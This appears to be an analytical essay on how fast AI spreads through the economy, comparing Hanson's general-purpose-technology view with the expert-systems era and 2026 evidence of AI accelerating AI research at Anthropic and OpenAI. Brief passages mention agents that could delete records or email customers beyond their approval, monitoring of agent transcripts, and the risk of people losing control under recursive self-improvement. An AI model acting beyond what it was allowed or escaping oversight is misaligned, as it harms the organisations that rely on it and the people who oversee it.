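In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says forecasters should start from the record of general-purpose technologies (the "GPTs" of the title), which many industries can use for many things, and should barely adjust for the details of the latest one. Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a large effect because firms first had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts said the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete, but Hanson thinks the economists who expected the usual slow pattern were basically right.

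Hanson also expects AI to take decades to have a big impact, meaning one that shows in national figures such as GDP growth or workforce participation. Millions of people paying about $10 a month for a chatbot is therefore not evidence against his forecast. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and admits that he believed the hype of the time. He follows the technical details less closely now and says he doesn't need them.

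Hanson also answers Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT. McAfee accepts that steam and electricity took decades but expects generative AI to act faster, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. So far, the share of American firms using AI is growing fast enough to go from 10% to 90% in about nine years, as McAfee's argument would suggest, but executives use it for only an hour and a half a week on average, which fits Hanson's reply.

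Hanson's argument is strongest on reorganisation, which takes managers and staff time whatever the new machine does. His case for ignoring the details of the technology is weaker. Earlier machine learning systems that spread quickly differed from those that spread slowly mainly in how much else had to change, and a forecaster can learn that only by looking at the technology and the work. Whether an AI agent can do part of the reorganising is another such detail, and the history of steam engines is no guide to it because they couldn't do any.

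The class of general-purpose technologies also contains only successes, because economists apply the label after a technology has changed many industries. Electricity and expert systems support different forecasts, though sceptics often cite them together as grounds for a modest one. Electricity spread slowly and ended up everywhere, so its logistic curve has a low b and a high ceiling K, while expert systems had a high b and a low K. If AI is like electricity, its effect should be enormous but late, and if it is like expert systems, its effect should be small and have mostly arrived.

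Hanson supports his view by pointing to four booms in both share prices and enthusiasm for automation. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. Three completed cases are a small sample, and expert systems fit the pattern badly because the business was collapsing about a decade before the 1990s share boom ended.

### How much like expert systems are today's models?

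A forecaster who used expert systems to estimate AI's cost per task or the number of people who will try it would be badly wrong, because expert systems were narrow, hand-built and expensive for each task. Digital needed a support group of 12 to configure computers, and a company that wanted a second task done had to start again with another specialist. A language model can attempt thousands of tasks from the start, over networks and on machines that customers already have, and its developer spreads the cost over millions of users. Consumers took up chatbots within months, without needing an employer's approval.

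AI also attracts far more investment than expert systems did. Senator puts annual investment in expert systems in 1985 at about $1 billion and corporate investment in AI in 2024 at over $252 billion, nearly ninety times as much after inflation, though the two totals probably don't cover the same things. Small firms made the special computers for expert systems and lost to general-purpose workstations, whereas some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI hardware. Today's suppliers are therefore less likely to disappear as those of the 1980s did. But Senator also cites one estimate that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function and another that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Wide trial with little lasting use would repeat the pattern of expert systems.

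Another objection is that a single failed boom is a small sample. A rule that goes back to Laplace gives a rough idea of how small. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often AI booms disappoint and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If d of the n booms so far have disappointed, the chance that the next one will is

(d + 1) / (n + 2)

With no cases, the chance is 50%. The expert systems boom alone raises it to 67%. A forecaster who thinks the differences make that boom only half as informative can set d and n to 0.5, which gives 60%. Senator also describes an earlier slump in the 1970s, after logic-based AI failed to cope with real problems and a report declared machine translation a failure. Counting both episodes in full gives 75%. None of these numbers justifies much confidence either way.

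There are far more cases of working programs inside organisations than of whole AI booms. Gill traced many separate systems, and other cases include eight systems at Nokia, the seven English health districts that adopted the Leeds program, and hundreds of hospitals with the Epic sepsis model. A forecaster can learn a good deal from the 1980s about maintenance, user acceptance and the cost of integration, but little about the fate of the present boom as a whole.

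Fisher and Severini describe another reason to reject the comparison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but says each gives way to another with a steeper curve, so overall progress keeps accelerating. On this view, expert systems were one curve in a series that continued with machine learning and language models, and their failure is weak evidence about AI in general. That is a fair argument about capability, but adoption builds less on earlier progress, because a hospital that had adapted to one program still had to find the staff and time for the next.

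Some of the differences make current AI harder to adopt. An expert system gave advice and a person acted on it, while an agent acts itself. The pump program could misdiagnose a pump, but it could not delete the maintenance records or email a customer. An agent with access to the company's systems could do both, so whoever approves it has to consider everything it can reach. Generality therefore makes knowledge easier to capture but permission harder to get. An expert system could also print the rules it had used, whereas Senator notes that people find it difficult if not impossible to examine the weights of a large model. He worries that competition will push companies to deploy systems before they understand the risks, and that a disaster would bring heavy regulation and dry up funding. No expert system was used widely enough, or controlled enough, to cause such a disaster.

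### A backtest from 1987

A backtest applies a forecasting method to a past date, using only what people knew then. For example, a backtest set in 1987 could forecast how widely companies would use expert systems by 1990.

By 1987, the evidence that expert systems were accurate was excellent. MYCIN had matched infectious disease specialists in a blind test, XCON had configured 95–98% of 80,000 orders correctly, and a trial with 16,737 patients had just shown that doctors diagnosed abdominal pain much better with the Leeds program. A forecaster who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that companies would use such programs wherever specialists were scarce. If each of the 500 largest American companies had ten jobs as demanding as configuring Digital's computers, the forecast would have been 5,000 major systems. Ten is a guess, but a modest one by the standards of the time.

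Figures on effort were also available. Digital had planned for five people to maintain and extend the rules of one system. Johnson had counted about 200 knowledge engineers in the United States at the start of 1982 and 700 in 1984. If the second count describes the middle of that year, their number was growing by about 65% a year and would have reached about 3,100 by mid-1987. At five per system, they could have maintained about 630 major systems, with nobody left to build more. If the same growth had continued until January 1990, there would have been 11,000 engineers, enough for 2,200 systems, while the accuracy forecast required 25,000.

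The table sets this beside two other questions the forecaster could have asked.

| Question in 1987 | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and measured effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many major US systems will there be in 1990? | About 5,000 | 630 to 2,200 | Several hundred |
| Will English hospitals keep using the Leeds program? | Nearly all will | Doctors will use it in under half of the intended cases | Two of seven districts still used it routinely after a year |
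| Will early systems stay in use? | Yes, if they meet their targets | Only where somebody pays for upkeep | About a third were thriving by 1992 |

The Leeds estimate comes from the 1986 trial, in which doctors used the program in about three-quarters of the intended cases and a research assistant operated it in 40% of those. Without the assistants, and if no doctor had taken over the typing, use would have fallen to 45% of the intended cases (0.75 × 0.6).

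A forecaster with effort figures would still have made mistakes. The count of knowledge engineers leaves out the several thousand small systems that people like Du Pont's chemists built for themselves. The revenue forecast might even have got worse, because a forecaster who knew that every system needed years of skilled work would naturally predict a large market for that work. INPUT predicted one, and its figure for professional services was roughly ten times too high. Companies that faced a large bill for integration mostly declined to pay it. To predict revenue, the forecaster also had to know whether customers thought the result was worth the total cost. Senator's example of medical diagnosis shows why it often wasn't. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's time, a program that did it instantly and perfectly would let the doctor see at most 11% more patients.

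The right figures are also easier to choose when the answer is known. A forecaster in 1987 could have used the engineers at Xerox, or assumed better tools would soon cut the five people to one.

Still, the effort figures would have corrected claims that go directly from a program's test score to the number of organisations using it or the amount of work it does. Many current forecasts do this, including the estimate that AI will raise productivity by 20% in ten years because it speeds up professionals' work in experiments. Forecasters can now count, as they could have in 1987, the hours that firms spend on checking, maintenance and approval for each hour of work they hand to AI. The correction does not apply to forecasts of what models will be able to do. Knowing how much work it took to maintain XCON would not have helped anyone in 1987 predict neural networks that write software.

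### Takeoff inside AI companies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats how fast AI diffuses and how fast it takes off as separate disputes, and the expert-system record bears mainly on diffusion. An AI company that automates its own research has nearly every advantage of the fast adopters of earlier machine learning. Its inputs are code and text. It owns the whole workflow, can test a new model within days, and needs few outside approvals to change how its researchers work. Most failed experiments waste only computing time.

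Digital was in a similar position with XCON, the best-known expert-system success of the period. XCON configured computers, but it did not write its own rules or help design its successor, and no other expert system of the time did so on a scale that mattered. The 1980s therefore offer no starting estimate for a product that speeds up its own development, the feedback that Davidson's takeoff model describes.

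Anthropic gave evidence about that feedback in its October 2026 filing to go public. It reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But code is an input, and coding agents at other firms increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* attempts to measure the research itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading 26%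 of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

On the logistic curve, going from 1% to 26% in six months implies a b of about 7, compared with 0.5 for the share of American firms using AI. This exaggerates the contrast, because it compares the depth of use at one company with the number of users across an economy. The ratings also come from the company's own model. But even a b half as high would be far outside the range of the technologies in Grübler's collection.

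OpenAI's use of agents grew similarly fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* valued its researchers' use at the prices customers pay. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

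### What METR found at Anthropic

Heavy use does not prove faster progress, so the most useful evidence comes from the evaluator METR. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

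METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

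Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested that the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

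Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers. METR said much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

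The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that replaces it.)

### Computing power, experiments and checking

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. A calculation in Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows how the bottlenecks would work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

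AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning algorithms that do more with the same compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth, software progress has to triple for total growth to double while compute grows at its usual rate. If software normally supplies two-thirds, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

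Software progress in turn needs researchers to have ideas and compute to test them. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that

software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, and researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

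The formula also shows how the need for experiments limits research. Ten times the labour makes software progress only about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. A stricter version treats labour and experiments as poor substitutes, with the elasticity of 0.5 that Acemoglu considered plausible for the tasks in an economy. In that version, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of software progress. Cotra's range of two to three times is at or above that ceiling, which is some evidence that experiments do not limit research so tightly. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, software progress needs to be only 1.8 times as fast, which the stricter version allows. Whether a software-driven takeoff is possible therefore depends heavily on which of METR's figures is more accurate.

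The need for people to check work limits AI companies as it does other software firms. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. It expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on code and experiments.

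The skills that AI research needs are also hard to measure. METR tests public models on them, and the full title of its November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describes these skills as "getting harder to measure". Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing what to research.

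### Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel

In late November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed these questions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they differ mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

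Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about software. In a software-only singularity, better AI uses a fixed stock of compute and data so much more effectively that it keeps improving itself, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for a loop that strong. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data to learn would then disappear quickly, and he expects people to lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Both think a 20% chance is already high enough to need a serious plan.

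Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much sooner than he used to suggest. In an earlier interview with Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. The comparison is close to Hanson's, but Erdil still moved his forecast when the evidence changed.

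Patel's forecast moved further. In December 2025 he found it odd that people who expected human-like AI soon were also enthusiastic about training models one skill at a time, since a model that learned as people do would not need such training. Earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

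Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is much better at proving things than at finding important questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company wants whatever improves training and has little use for theory. He argues that much progress comes from persistence and from connecting existing ideas, and cites a friend at an AI company who believes that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

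In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn. He expects AI research to be automated first, since its results are easy to check, and other white-collar work to follow.

The expert-system record is relevant only to the second half of that forecast. R1 was in use for six months before anyone discovered that Digital's plant started work on incomplete orders. If expertise in medicine or law contains many facts like that one, an AI company can teach them to a model only by putting it to work in hospitals and law firms, so adoption would limit capability too. Kokotajlo would answer that a model able to learn quickly from little experience needs only a short time in each workplace.

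Even if Patel is right about 2030, the economy could take longer to change. If AI does 1% of its eventual work in 2030, as in the first section's example, it will reach 50% in about 2039 at the rate American firms have adopted AI so far, or in 2032 at the rate implied by Anthropic's revenue.
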